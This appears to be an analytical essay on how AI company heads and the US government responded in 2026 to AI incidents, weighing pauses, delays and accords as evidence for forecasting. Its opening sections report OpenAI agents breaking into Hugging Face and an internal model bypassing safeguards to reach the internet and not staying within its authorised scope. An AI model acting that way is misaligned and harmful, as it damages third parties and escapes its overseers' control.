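OpenAI's next steps disrupted its work more. Axios reports that Sam Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. According to another Axios report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the August pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI still began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

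Later that month, an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions cost OpenAI money, since a company that withholds a nearly finished product loses sales, but only OpenAI knows how much.

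Anthropic, whose models had caused similar but less severe incidents, also slowed some of its work in August. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the leading companies that month as "sort of paused", although they had no formal agreement. Because the two rivals had similar accidents and reacted in similar ways, their situation is the better explanation for the slowdowns.

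The pauses may also have been repairs, since any company head might stop to fix a product that breaks into other companies' computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who took part in the AI Futures Project exercise, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's changes were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

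Even when treated as repairs, the pauses are evidence against the simplest racing assumption, that company heads ignore every warning. They fit better with a model in which company heads race until an accident becomes public. But the accident gave OpenAI much clearer evidence than Halden's testers have, so the pauses don't show what Altman would do about a system that might be hiding something.

### Amodei's call and his rivals' answers

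In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a global agreement. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was admitting evaluators, and he added that pacing did not mean halting training.

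A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, but it need not slow down. Altman promised to match the commitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judges that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. On that account, they have not kept the part of the promise that would have required them to give up the most.

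The other company heads gave different answers. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made his own proposal in July for a standards body that would test the most advanced models across the industry. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that his company had held back a model.

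Musk gave up nothing by posting, while Meta probably lost something through Zuckerberg's delay. A designer who relied on their statements would still make Musk cautious and Zuckerberg the racer. Because Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, the delay may be stronger evidence about him than a similar delay would be about a chief executive with a powerful board. It may also have been an ordinary product delay with a flattering explanation.

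Commercial position alone predicts some of the leaders' answers. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the call to slow down, and UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company. The head of a company that is behind has the opposite incentive, since a general slowdown would restrain the leading companies most.

Altman's statements are more informative when they go against his known preferences. In November he wrote that limits on superintelligence were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", because he loves technological acceleration. This suggests events had changed his mind. But he had already reversed his position on licences for powerful AI, so a designer shouldn't assume his latest view is permanent.

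### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the decision.

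Anthropic postponed a training run as a precaution, whereas OpenAI had paused after its models misbehaved. Anthropic's delay is therefore the decision that year most likely to have been a leader's personal choice. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

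The delay may have little effect on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These estimates don't include the harm to Anthropic, which could lose customers over six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later.

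Anthropic has given up some of its capabilities work as well as the missed starting date. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Anthropic would not need to move so many staff if the announcement were only for publicity.

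The sceptics' best argument is about timing, since the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the business risks in its October filing for investors. Anthropic also released new versions of its products in November, and nobody outside the company can check when it had planned to start pretraining. The filing makes the announcement look like old news, but it is also good evidence that Anthropic did postpone something, because false statements to investors carry legal penalties.

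Critics have also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. A financial motive is also possible, because each new model costs more than the last and investors may welcome slower spending.

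The delay also shows why a forecast needs precise wording. Suppose someone had given a 10% chance that "Anthropic will pause in 2026". A judge who counts the postponed training run as a pause would give that forecast a Brier score of 0.81. Another judge could give it 0.01, because other research continued and Amodei said that pausing is undesirable.

### What the American government did

Donald Trump's public statements fit the assumption that governments back the race. In September he dismissed calls for AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports.

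The administration's actions fit less well. Earlier in the summer, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan describes. These restrictions hurt two leading American companies. But a government that restricts its own companies' models to keep them away from China is still racing.

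On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026), the Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so the companies gave up very little by signing it. They may have signed because they sincerely want common rules, or because they hope to avoid compulsory ones.

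No other American president faced the same choices, so the closest available comparison is between the same president's actions at different times. Axios traces the government's new role as a gatekeeper to April, when Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit hidden security flaws in widely used software. The president hadn't changed, which suggests that the new capability caused the shift. It doesn't show that another president would have responded the same way.

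An exercise could reflect this by giving the president the goal of keeping America ahead of China, rather than the goal of supporting American companies. The two goals lead to the same decision when a company asks for more electricity, but to opposite decisions when it wants to sell a model that is good at hacking.

### Hindsight and the limits of one year

Someone who chooses the questions after the event can make almost any assumption look good or bad. In January 2026, a forecaster who assumed that AI leaders would race might have given a 5% chance that OpenAI would pause training of its most capable models during the year, and also a 5% chance that it would stop training them for six continuous months. OpenAI did pause, but not for six continuous months, so the first forecast scores 0.90, which is close to the worst possible, and the second scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect.

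Kokotajlo's response to the July letter is a partial remedy. He became more hopeful about how people would handle AI and published his old probabilities beside the new ones, stressing that all of them were guesses. Anyone can now see what he thought before the letter, including Kokotajlo himself, who might otherwise have misremembered the old figures.

A single year is also too short to establish a leader's character. Profiles of Amodei might have described him in February as someone who abandons safety promises when they threaten his company's position, and in December as someone who delays his main product without being forced to. Each profile would have cited a real decision, and the two decisions were about nine months apart.

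Luck also affects these judgements. The year's most serious breach was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so Altman had to respond to a public emergency, while Amodei had the chance to act before one. If Anthropic's agents had carried out the attack, observers might have judged the two men's temperaments the other way round.

A designer could run a better test by forecasting whether Anthropic will begin pretraining by 31 January 2027, once using only the company's position and once adding what Amodei has said and done. Amodei has warned that he will extend the delay if Anthropic's security isn't good enough by January. The designer should decide in advance who will judge whether pretraining has begun. One of Anthropic's outside evaluators would be a good choice, because the public can't see when a training run starts.
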